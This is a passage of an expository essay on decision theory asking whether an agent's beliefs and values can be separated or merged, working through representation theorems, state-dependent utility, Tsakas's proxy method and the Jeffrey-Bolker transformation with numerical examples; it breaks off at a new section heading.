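# When Beliefs and Values Can Be Merged in the Design of an Agent

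## What are beliefs and values, and what would it mean to merge them?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, an animal, or a computer program. The standard theory describes an agent by its beliefs and its values. Its beliefs are a function P that assigns a probability to each way the world might be. Its values are a function U that assigns each outcome a number, called a utility, for how good the agent considers it. Decision theorists usually treat P and U as separate, so that one could change while the other stayed the same. In several cases they are less separate than that, and in some the separation disappears.

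The theory joins the two by taking an average. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s|a) U(s,a)

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s|a) is the probability of state s given that the agent does a, and U(s,a) is the utility of what a leads to in that state. The agent should choose the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6 whatever the walker does. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in either weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

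The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. Suppose the same three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8. The walker ranks them exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, would not change any choice. A change of belief could, however, since with the original utilities the walker leaves the umbrella once the probability of rain drops below 0.5. So an onlooker who sees somebody set out without an umbrella cannot tell from that alone whether this person expects sunshine or doesn't much mind getting wet.

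### Why the two seem different

Evidence bears on beliefs and values differently. A forecast of clear skies gives the walker a reason to lower the probability of rain, but no forecast could show that the walker is wrong to dislike being wet. The forecast does change how much the walker wants the umbrella, because the umbrella is only a means of staying dry and the theory attaches utilities to final outcomes.

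The theorist has to describe outcomes in enough detail that each has a single utility. A bathing suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so having a bathing suit at the beach and having one at the courts must count as different outcomes. The clean separation between belief and value therefore depends partly on how the theorist chooses to describe outcomes.

Philosophers have a second way to distinguish beliefs from values, called direction of fit. In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket differ, the mistake is in what the shopper put in the basket, whereas if the detective's record and the basket differ, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are supposed to match the world. Desires are like the shopping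 list because the person who has them tries to make the world match them.

The idea comes from David Hume, who held that a desire, unlike a belief, is not a copy of anything. The Humean theory of motivation adds that motivation always requires a desire, so nobody acts from belief alone. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists "besire" theorists among the theory's opponents. The name combines "belief" and "desire", because these theorists think one state can sometimes be both.

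Direction of fit is a metaphor, and it has proved hard to state literally. On the philosopher Michael Smith's 1994 account, a belief that p tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that p is false, while a desire that p tends to endure and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, replied with counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan really wants her team to win, but she stops wanting it when the team starts losing.

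A dilemma underlies the counterexamples. If the perception in Smith's test is a mere appearance, the person may dismiss it and keep the belief. If the person accepts it as evidence, it already involves a belief, so the account explains belief in terms of belief. This does seem to rule out using direction of fit to define belief from scratch. It can still be used more modestly, to compare how the different parts of one particular agent react to a specified input.

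The usual definitions of belief and desire are also circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about, which defines desire in terms of belief. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who worked out much of this theory in the 1920s, described the strength of a belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, but what a person is prepared to do depends on what they want.

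### Getting P and U out of preferences

Decision theorists break into the circle by starting from preferences and deriving both P and U at once. A representation theorem proves that this is possible. It shows that for any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, there is a P and a U such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

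John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known such theorem in the 1940s, for choices among lotteries whose chances are known in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out their four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
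- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if two lotteries share a component, that component makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers.

This theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it yields only U. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived the probabilities too, by inferring them from preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails must think heads more likely, provided the prize is worth just as much either way. Savage made that proviso an axiom, known as state neutrality. If an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, exactly one P fits them, and U is fixed except for its unit and zero point.

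Ramsey's version turns the idea into a formula. Take a bet that pays $1 if p is true and nothing otherwise. Then, as Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, lays it out,

P(p) = [U(bet) − U($0)] / [U($1) − U($0)]

If the bet's utility is two thirds of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of a dollar, the person believes p to degree 2/3. The title of Elliott's paper refers to an objection by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who imagine a monk with opinions about which mountain stands across the valley but no preferences. Every outcome has the same utility for him, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Elliott accepts that this example refutes any view on which beliefs are nothing more than a person's current preferences, though he doubts that many people ever held such a view. He defends subtler accounts that still tie belief closely to preference.

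More generally, several philosophers have pointed out that an agent whose preferences fit some P and U need not actually have that P and U. The same preferences also fit a description on which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and the agent does something other than maximise expected utility. Showing that P and U are the agent's actual beliefs and values takes a further argument, which the theorems don't supply.

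### Wei Dai's question

Even if we accept this mathematics, we can still ask why preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all. Wei Dai (2009) asked this in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. He thought the question mattered because people treat beliefs as right or wrong but are much more reluctant to treat values that way. For instance, schemes for extrapolating what humanity would want freely correct people's beliefs but treat their values with respect. This difference in treatment would be hard to justify if the distinction between beliefs and values were an accident of notation.

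He divided the puzzle into two parts. One is why preferences have the structure of an expected utility, and most of the answer depends on the Independence axiom. The usual defence of the axioms is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each trade round the circle and ends up with what they started with, minus the money. Wei Dai objected that this argument supports only Transitivity, since preferences can be transitive and still violate Independence.

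People don't reliably satisfy Independence either. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets in 100 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500. This switch violates Independence, and no assignment of utilities to the three amounts can account for it. Wei Dai said only that human preferences satisfy Independence approximately, which is probably about as much as anyone can claim.

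The other half of the puzzle is why, given the structure, agents should represent it as one probability function and one utility function. Vladimir Nesov had shown that two probability functions will do equally well, and that one can mix them until neither is clearly the beliefs. In the comments Wei Dai offered two tentative answers:

- Updating is cheaper. When evidence arrives, an agent with a P and a U has to revise P and can leave U alone. An agent with two probability functions has to revise both, so the usual form needs "only half of the Bayesian updating".
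- Sharing information is easier. Evolution may have pushed people towards similar starting probabilities and moved their differences into utility. If two people begin from the same probabilities and trust each other, one can simply report a conclusion, and the other can adopt it without going through the raw evidence.

Another commenter suggested that beliefs are easier to reuse in planning and inference when they are kept separate from values. On this view, a sea slug or a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't separate the two because the extra machinery isn't worth it.

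These conjectures about what is convenient seem plausible. If they are right, agents of a certain complexity have reason to separate beliefs from values. But the conjectures give no reason to think that every agent must do so, or that there is only one correct place to draw the line.

### Three senses of merging

"Merging" beliefs and values can mean at least three things, and an agent may exhibit one without the others.

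**Interchangeability** means that different pairs of P and U produce exactly the same choices. The umbrella gives a small example. Multiply every utility in the rain by 1.2 and every utility in the dry by 0.8, and lower the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.5 to compensate:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker: probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
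| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second walker: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Take umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Multiplying each probability by its utility gives the same number for both walkers, so they will agree about any act whose utilities follow the same rule. But being dry and encumbered is now worth 6 when it rains and 4 when it doesn't, which violates Savage's state neutrality.

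**Reduction** means restating a value as a belief, or a goal as a probability. The simplest example is an old view, perhaps held by Socrates, that to want tea is to believe tea is good. If so, a complete list of somebody's beliefs would already include everything they want.

**Shared storage** means that one internal quantity carries both belief and value, so neither can be edited alone. A commenter on Wei Dai's post gave the example of a weight on a spring. If someone pulls the weight away from its resting place, the force in the spring is the only thing in the system that registers the displacement, and it also drives the weight back. It is a stretch to credit a spring with beliefs, and the commenter asked where between springs and people the distinction between belief and value begins to form. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) offers an answer for simple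 minds. It proposes that some representations describe and direct at once, and that they are more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, which need extra machinery to combine them before they can lead to action.

### Three tests

To find out whether a supposed merger is real, and of which kind, one can ask how the agent behaves when something changes.

**Does the agent choose differently over a wider range of options?** Another commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined an agent who likes a banana twice as much as an apple and is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. It would also be indifferent if it believed the chance was 20% and liked bananas five times as much as apples, so the two sets of attitudes are interchangeable for this choice. The commenter suspected that swapping them could cause inconsistencies elsewhere, and it does. If the agent is offered a certain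 banana or three apples, and three apples are worth three times as much as one, it takes the apples with its original attitudes and the banana with the altered ones.

**Does it respond differently to new evidence?** The two walkers pass this test as well as the first. Suppose both hear a forecast that is twice as likely on a dry day as on a wet one. The first walker's probability of rain falls to about 0.43 and the second's to about 0.33, and both now leave the umbrella at home. As long as they agree on how strongly the evidence supports rain or dry weather, it multiplies their matching products by the same factors, so they always keep making the same choices. The test works differently for reduction. If wanting tea is believing that tea is good, evidence about whether tea is good should change the want directly, with no separate adjustment to the person's values.

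**Does it respond differently when its goal is changed?** The two walkers respond differently if somebody resets the utility of getting wet from 0 to 1.8 in each of them. For the first walker, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella becomes 0.6 × 1.8 + 4 = 5.08, which is more than the 5 for taking it, so it now leaves the umbrella. For the second, it becomes 0.5 × 1.8 + 4 = 4.9, so it still takes the umbrella, even though no choice or forecast could distinguish the two agents. To get the same result from the second walker, the editor would have to rescale the new utility too, and enter 2.16.

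The third test also bears on shared storage. Wei Dai's commenters argued about a dog that is jabbed with a hot poker whenever it barks and soon stops barking. One held that the dog has learned to believe that barking brings the poker, and still dislikes pain as much as before. Another thought it more likely that the jabs had weakened the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking, in which case there is no fact about whether a belief or a value has changed. Both accounts explain why the dog is quiet, but giving it something that abolishes pain might show which is right. If the dog has a separate belief about the poker, it no longer has a reason to keep quiet and should be willing to bark straight away, whereas weakened connections would keep it mostly quiet until it had barked a few times without pain.

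## Do an agent's choices reveal its beliefs and its values separately?

The two walkers always chose alike because their utilities made up exactly for the difference in their probabilities. For any agent that maximises expected utility, we can construct another with different probabilities that makes the same choices, provided the utility of a prize may depend on the state of the world when the agent receives it. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, and it is common enough. A hot meal is worth more on a cold day, and money may be worth less to somebody too ill to spend it.

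Write Uₛ(x) for the utility of prize x in state s. Take any other probability function Q that gives positive probability to the same states as P, and define new utilities

U*ₛ(x) = [P(s) / Q(s)] Uₛ(x)

If act a yields the prize a(s) in state s, its expected utility under the new pair is

Σₛ Q(s) [P(s) / Q(s)] Uₛ(a(s)) = Σₛ P(s) Uₛ(a(s))

The Qs cancel, so every act keeps its expected utility and the agent makes the same choices. Those choices determine only the product P(s)Uₛ(x), up to a common scale factor and an additive constant for each state.

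Since Q can be almost anything, one could attribute the same probabilities to every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently those agents behave, as Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D*. Every agent could, for instance, be assigned equal probabilities for all states. Someone who bets heavily on rain and someone who bets heavily on sunshine would then have the same beliefs about the weather and differ only in whether they value money more in rain or in sunshine. Economists often assume that several people start from the same probabilities, but that assumption rules out very little behaviour unless something else fixes the utilities.

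Choices don't even reveal whether an agent assigns a state probability zero. An agent who would give up nothing for a prize in some state may be sure that the state won't occur, or may not care what it gets if it does. So Q can also assign positive probability to a state to which P assigns zero, provided the utility paired with Q is constant in that state. But any state in which prizes affect the agent's choices must have positive probability.

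Values come out of this better than beliefs. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by one positive number leaves the order of the prizes in that state as it was, along with the relative sizes of the gaps between them and the agent's attitude to risk. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about what the agent wants in the rain and what it wants in the dry, but not whether a dollar in the rain is worth more to it than a dollar in the dry. (In Richard Jeffrey's theory, where agents assign probabilities to their own acts as well, a different exchange between the two is possible, called the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation.)

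### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example of the problem in 1990. An agent doesn't know tomorrow's exchange rate, which will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. It values money in proportion to the amount. It is indifferent among three tickets, one for each rate, that pay $1 if that rate occurs and nothing otherwise.

An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every rate will conclude that each rate has probability 1/3. A second observer keeps accounts in yen and assumes that a yen is worth the same at every rate. To this observer the tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen, so the agent's indifference means that

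100 q₁ = 125 q₂ = 150 q₃

and since the three probabilities must add up to 1, they are 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

| Yen per dollar | Probability if dollars are constant in value | Probability if yen are constant in value | Yen probability × yen paid by the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 | 40.54 |
| 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 | 40.54 |
| 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 | 40.54 |

The two observers will always agree about what the agent does next. For example, the agent might be offered a choice between $1 if the first exchange rate holds and 110 yen if the second holds. In dollars, the options have expected values of 0.333 and 0.88 × 0.333 = 0.293. In yen, they have expected values of 40.5 and 110 × 0.3243 = 35.7. Both observers expect the agent to choose the dollar, and both value the yen option at 88% of the dollar option.

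Both of them assume that the utility of money is independent of the state, but each makes the assumption about a different currency. It can't be true of both currencies, because the exchange rate between them changes with the state. So an observer who assumes state-independent utility must also specify which prizes the assumption is about, and can't determine this from the agent's choices.

### Where Savage's uniqueness comes from

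Savage's theorem gives a unique P only among descriptions in which U does not depend on the state. One of his axioms requires that an agent who prefers prize x to prize y outright also prefer x to y given any event that matters to its choices. Another requires that the agent's bets rank events by likelihood in the same order whatever the stakes. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a simpler version of the theorem, in which the prizes are themselves lotteries with known chances, and one of their axioms requires the agent to rank these lotteries the same way in every state. Such axioms guarantee that a state-independent U exists, but not that it is the agent's own.

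Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the gap with a story that goes back to letters between Aumann and Savage. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion of her chances is worth having, and a decision theorist tries to learn it by offering him bets. In every version of the story, $x is worth x to him if she lives, but the versions differ in what money is worth to him if she dies.

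| Mr Smith if she dies | Worth of $x to him then | His own probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent order of likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | An impossible event is likelier than her death |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She lives with probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband's choices reveal that he values money differently if his wife dies, because they break Savage's axiom about stakes. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.1 chance that she will be home within the week. A $100 prize on that event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and the same prize on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, so he seems to think the quick recovery is likelier. With a $9 prize, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he seems to think her death is likelier. The ascetic husband, who would rather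 have less money if she dies, breaks the other axiom.

The devastated and the downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, so the decision theorist gets no warning. For the downhearted man, probability times utility is 0.5 × 1 for a dollar if his wife lives and 0.5 × 0.5 for a dollar if she dies, a ratio of two to one. A theorist who insists on state-independent utility has to attribute the whole difference to belief.

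Savage answered by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived" are different prizes. But his theory needs preferences over every way of attaching prizes to states, including an act that yields "$50 and she has lived" even if the operation kills her. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) quotes Savage as writing in the letters that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it", at least until somebody found something better. Ramsey's formula for belief in p has the same weakness, since it works only if a dollar is worth as much when p is true as when it is false.

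In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin proved, without the assumption and from axioms weaker than Savage's, that a consistent agent still ranks acts by adding up, for each state, a number that depends on the state and on what the agent receives in it. His axioms provide no way to split that number into a probability and a utility.

### Impatience, or a risk that everything ends

One case of this is so familiar that people rarely notice it. Economists often describe an agent that discounts the future by a constant factor, say 0.95 per period, so that it values a stream of benefits u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

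u₀ + 0.95 u₁ + 0.95² u₂ + …

A discount factor of 0.95 is usually taken as impatience, meaning that the agent is sure the next period will come and cares about it 95% as much as about this one. The same sum is also the expected total for an agent that cares equally about every period but believes there is a 5% chance at the end of each that everything stops, with nothing good or bad afterwards, because its probability of reaching period t is 0.95ᵗ. The two can also be combined. For example, a 2% chance of ending and a discount factor of about 0.969 give 0.98 × 0.969 ≈ 0.95.

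The two agents will make the same choices between streams of benefits, but a choice that affects the danger would distinguish them. Both value one unit of benefit per period forever at 1/0.05 = 20. If the chance of ending were halved, the patient agent would value the same stream at 1/0.025 = 40, so it should be willing to give up a lot for the change. The impatient agent should give up nothing, because it doesn't believe in the danger.

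Financial markets supply the other everyday case. Consider contracts that each pay $1 in one state of the economy and nothing in the others. If one scales their prices so that they add up to 1, the results behave like probabilities, and traders call them risk-neutral probabilities because they would be the beliefs of someone who valued every dollar alike. For an ordinary investor they are proportional to

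P(s) × (the value to the investor of an extra dollar in s)

Suppose an investor thinks a crash has probability 0.1 and expects an extra dollar to be worth twice as much after a crash as otherwise. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.2 for a crash and 0.9 for no crash, which scale to about 0.18 and 0.82. To an observer, this investor looks like someone who thinks a crash has an 18% chance.

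In 1995 the decision analyst Robert Nau examined what an observer could learn by watching which small gambles for money a person accepts. The observer gets the person's risk-neutral probabilities, which are probabilities distorted by the value of extra money in each state, and utilities distorted the opposite way. The distortions cancel when the observer works out the person's best decision, so a decision adviser does not need the undistorted figures. Trade makes those figures even harder to infer. An investor who finds crash insurance cheap buys more of it, which makes an extra dollar after a crash less valuable to that investor. The investor keeps buying until the probability of a crash, multiplied by the value of that dollar, matches the price. In a market where everyone can do this freely, people with quite different opinions about a crash end up with the same risk-neutral probabilities.

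### Ways to separate them

If ordinary bets can't separate P from U, an observer needs some other kind of evidence. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed using hypothetical preferences, meaning what the agent would prefer if the states had stipulated probabilities. For example, the observer could ask the downhearted Mr Smith to suppose that his wife has a 0.8 chance of surviving. He would say that $10 if she lives is as good as $80 if she dies, a rate of eight to one. The stipulated odds explain only a factor of four, so a dollar must be worth twice as much to him if she lives. In his real bets the rate is two to one, which the difference in utility fully explains, so he must think she is as likely to live as to die.

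The method assumes that Mr Smith can set his own opinion aside and reason from the stipulated one, and that money means the same to him in the supposition as in life. His answers can't confirm this if every option he compares carries the same stipulated probabilities, because the rescaling of P and U then works inside the supposition too. Baccelli cites a proof that the 1983 version does not fix beliefs uniquely. A stronger version by Karni and Schmeidler also has the agent compare options with different stipulated probabilities, such as "$100 and she has lived" with "$0 and she has died". Nobody could face that choice, since her survival and her death would both have to be certain. Baccelli calls these comparisons "impossible choices". Such comparisons can show that the devastated husband refuses to bet on her death because he is indifferent to money, not because he is certain she will live,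 but they can't recover his probability.

The economist Jacques Drèze preferred to rely on real choices, and from 1961 he studied agents who can influence which state occurs. His example was an archer. If someone offers an archer $100 for missing the target, he may miss on purpose, which normally makes the bet an unreliable measure of what he believes about his skill. Economists call this moral hazard. Drèze realised that it could be useful, because an agent who can change the probabilities of the states shows how much it cares which one occurs when it changes them.

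The algebra is short for two states. Suppose a rival description multiplies the agent's utilities by k₁ in the first state and k₂ in the second. To leave every choice unchanged, it must divide the probabilities by the same factors, and the results must still add up to 1. If the true probabilities are always 0.5 and 0.5, the only requirement is

0.5/k₁ + 0.5/k₂ = 1

which has any number of solutions, including one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But if the agent can also bring about probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the same factors must satisfy

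0.8/k₁ + 0.2/k₂ = 1

The only solution to both equations is k₁ = k₂ = 1, so the rival description is the same as the original. Baccelli (2019) proves the general result in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. With n states, the rival description must be the same as the original if the agent's acts produce n probability functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

This version of the argument assumes that the agent loses nothing by exerting influence, or loses the same amount whichever way it is exerted. It also assumes that the factors k don't vary from one act to another. If they could, the original problem would recur for each act, and Baccelli's only defence of ruling this out is that such utilities are hard to interpret. The agent also needs some influence. An archer has it, as does someone deciding whether to pay to lower the risk that everything ends, but Mr Smith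 in the waiting room has none.

Drèze held that an agent's probabilities can be defined precisely only if the agent can influence events. Baccelli disagrees, because the algebra requires only that different acts go with different probabilities, and this can happen without influence. In one well-known model, an agent who is unsure of the odds has a set of probability functions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Under the same assumptions, the agent's choices reveal this set if it is varied enough. The choices of an agent who maximises expected utility and has no influence over events still don't reveal its probabilities. So an agent's probabilities can be harder to infer when it follows the standard theory exactly than when it departs from it. However, the set of functions may reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as well as its beliefs, so identifying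 the set may not isolate the beliefs.

### The wife and the drug trial

Elias Tsakas, an economist at Maastricht, published another method in 2025 that uses only ordinary bets, but on a larger set of events. He imagines a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, who may recover within a year. We want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. This implies that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery only if money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. Because she loves him, she may have much less use for money if he doesn't.

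Paying her for an accurate forecast would not help. The standard method, a quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that her best report under this rule depends on the same product of belief and utility as her choice of insurance does, so she would again report 90%.

Now suppose her husband enters a trial of a new drug without knowing it. She knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy, because questions about it stand in for questions about recovery. The observer asks her two things:

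- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.80.
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.40.

The observer can pay her for the accuracy of each answer, paying for the first only if he recovers and for the second only if he doesn't. Each payment is made in only one state of his health, so it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other.

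Her two answers have to average out to the known 50%. If r is her probability of recovery once the trial is under way, then 0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50, which gives r = 0.25. The four combinations follow:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo does nothing, so her belief that he will recover if given the placebo is the same as it would be without a trial. That probability is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 10%, rather than the 90% inferred from the insurance. Solving for the utilities in the insurance case with this 10% shows that a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

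Tsakas made these numbers up to show the method, and an actual person might not give such neat answers. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the answers. If the wife had answered 0.45 instead of 0.40 to the second question, her probability of recovery without the drug would have been just under 6%.

The method needs four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. A drug with lasting side effects would break this.
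- Some event involving the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief as it was. If the husband knew about the trial, hope alone might affect his recovery.
- She accepts the announced 50%.
- She thinks the drug makes a difference. If she gave the same answer to both questions, every value of r would fit.

Her bets can test only the last of these, and only if we accept the first. Tsakas compares his method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, which also lets a researcher replace a hard-to-believe assumption with a more defensible one about something else. If the drug is unsuitable, the observer can use a gene that half of all men carry and that is linked to recovery, or a prediction that came from either a real expert or a charlatan. It seems much easier to believe that a wife doesn't care which pill her husband took than that she doesn't care whether he can walk. The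 method still needs an assumption about utility, though a less demanding one than Savage's.

### Is there an actual belief to find?

All of this assumes, as Tsakas does, that the wife has a definite probability in her head and that the right method would find it. He treats her actual belief as real but unobservable, and concedes that her choices could show that a proxy is unsuitable but could never prove that one is suitable. He adds that readers who don't share his view can keep the mathematics and call whatever number the method produces a "belief".

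Nau is more sceptical. Baccelli quotes him as holding that a true probability makes sense only if we take it as basic and learn it from "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Choices reveal the products of probability and utility, which Nau thinks are enough to explain what people do and to advise them. Baccelli objects that we often want to know what somebody believes so that we can use it ourselves, as when we consult a local expert about an election. If the expert hates one candidate so much that she wouldn't care about any winnings if he won, her bets will mislead us about his chances. Baccelli concludes that decision theorists must either stop claiming to measure beliefs or accept evidence other than choices, and he favours the second.

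The disagreement is about what a belief should explain besides bets. Nau is right about bets on the husband's recovery, because every admissible pair of P and U predicts them equally well. But Tsakas points out that someone might also want to predict whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer. It's hard to treat 10% and 90% as two notations for the same opinion when the question is whether her husband will be able to travel. If her plans, her answers about the trial and what she tells her friends all fit 10%, we have good reason to call that her belief. If they point to different numbers, it is much less clear that any one of them must be her real belief. A computer program that stores its probabilities in one table and its utilities in another is an easier case. Each table has definite contents, but someone who saw only the program's choices could not work them out. Anyone trying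 to infer what people value from what they do has the same problem.

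## What changes when an agent assigns probabilities to its own acts?

Savage's agent has probabilities for the weather but none for its own choices, because Savage treated acts, states and outcomes as three different kinds of thing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, "I take the umbrella", "it rains" and "I get wet" are all propositions, and the agent has a probability P and a desirability V for each. A proposition's desirability is the agent's expected utility given that the proposition is true, or roughly how welcome the news would be.

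One rule connects the two. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a swim with friends that may bring on cramp. Suppose the swim is worth 10 without cramp and −30 with it, and the chance of cramp is 5%. The desirability of the swim is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. The −30 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The usual axioms for the theory assume that every proposition divides further in this way, so there are no final outcomes, and every desirability depends partly on belief.

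Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it requires the agent to imagine less. Savage's agent must rank gambles that could not exist, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what, and ranks only propositions that it already has opinions about.

To choose between two acts, the agent compares their desirabilities. How likely it thought each act was doesn't affect the comparison, because V(left) averages only over the cases in which it goes left. But the theory counts an act as evidence. Suppose you are in a prisoners' dilemma against a twin who thinks as you do. You each get 5 if you both act nicely and 1 if you both act nastily. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will do whatever you do, then V(nice) = 4.5 and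 V(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so the theory favours acting nicely. Most people object that your choice has no effect on your twin, and that you do better by being nasty whatever your twin does. Broome accepts this as an objection to a theory of decision, but he defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of value, because it would be good news to learn that you were going to act nicely.

### Two sets of beliefs for the same preferences

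The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presented both an existence theorem and a uniqueness theorem. Apart from requiring a complete and continuous ranking, he needs two axioms:

- Averaging: if the agent prefers A to B and they can't both be true, "A or B" ranks between them.
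- Impartiality: if A and B are equally desirable, the agent's preferences about combining each of them with some third proposition must always give the same verdict on whether A and B are equally likely.

To illustrate impartiality, suppose A and B both have desirability 0, and C has desirability 10 and probability 0.1. If A has probability 0.1, then V(A or C) = 5, and if B has probability 0.3, then V(B or C) = 2.5. So an agent that prefers "A or C" to "B or C" shows that it thinks A is less likely than B.

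One might expect enough such comparisons to settle P completely, but they don't. Any P and V can be replaced by

P′(A) = P(A) [cV(A) + d]

V′(A) = [aV(A) + b] / [cV(A) + d]

without changing a single preference, provided that ad − bc is positive, that cV + d is positive for every proposition, and that the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. It works because

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) [V(A) − V(B)] / ([cV(A) + d] [cV(B) + d])

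Everything multiplying V(A) − V(B) is positive, so A ranks above B under the new description exactly when it did under the old one.

For an example, take Eve, whom Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, imagine waiting to hear from a journal. It may reject her paper, ask for a revision or accept it. If we apply the figures from their numerical example to her, two quite different sets of attitudes fit the same preferences. (Here a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.5.)

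| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Revision | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Accepted | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Accepted or rejected | 2/3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| Accepted or revision | 2/3 | 0.75 | 5/6 | 0.9 |

On both descriptions, Eve is indifferent between hearing that the journal wants a revision and hearing that it has definitely accepted or rejected the paper. The primed Eve is more hopeful, but for her acceptance is a smaller improvement over a revision. Samet and Schmeidler prove that this trade-off holds for any finite list of outcomes. They call one description more "optimistic" than another when it gives relatively more probability to the better of any two outcomes. They show that the matching utilities are then more "content", meaning that later steps up the scale are worth relatively less.

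This leaves much less freedom than state-dependent utility, which let an observer assign equal probabilities to everyone. Once we fix the unit and zero point of V, only one number remains to choose. Eve's chance of acceptance can be anything between 0 and 2/3, but her chance of a revision is 1/3 in every description, because a revision is as desirable as her prospects overall. Switching descriptions multiplies a proposition's probability by a factor that depends only on its desirability, so the ratio of the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions never changes.

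### When beliefs become unique

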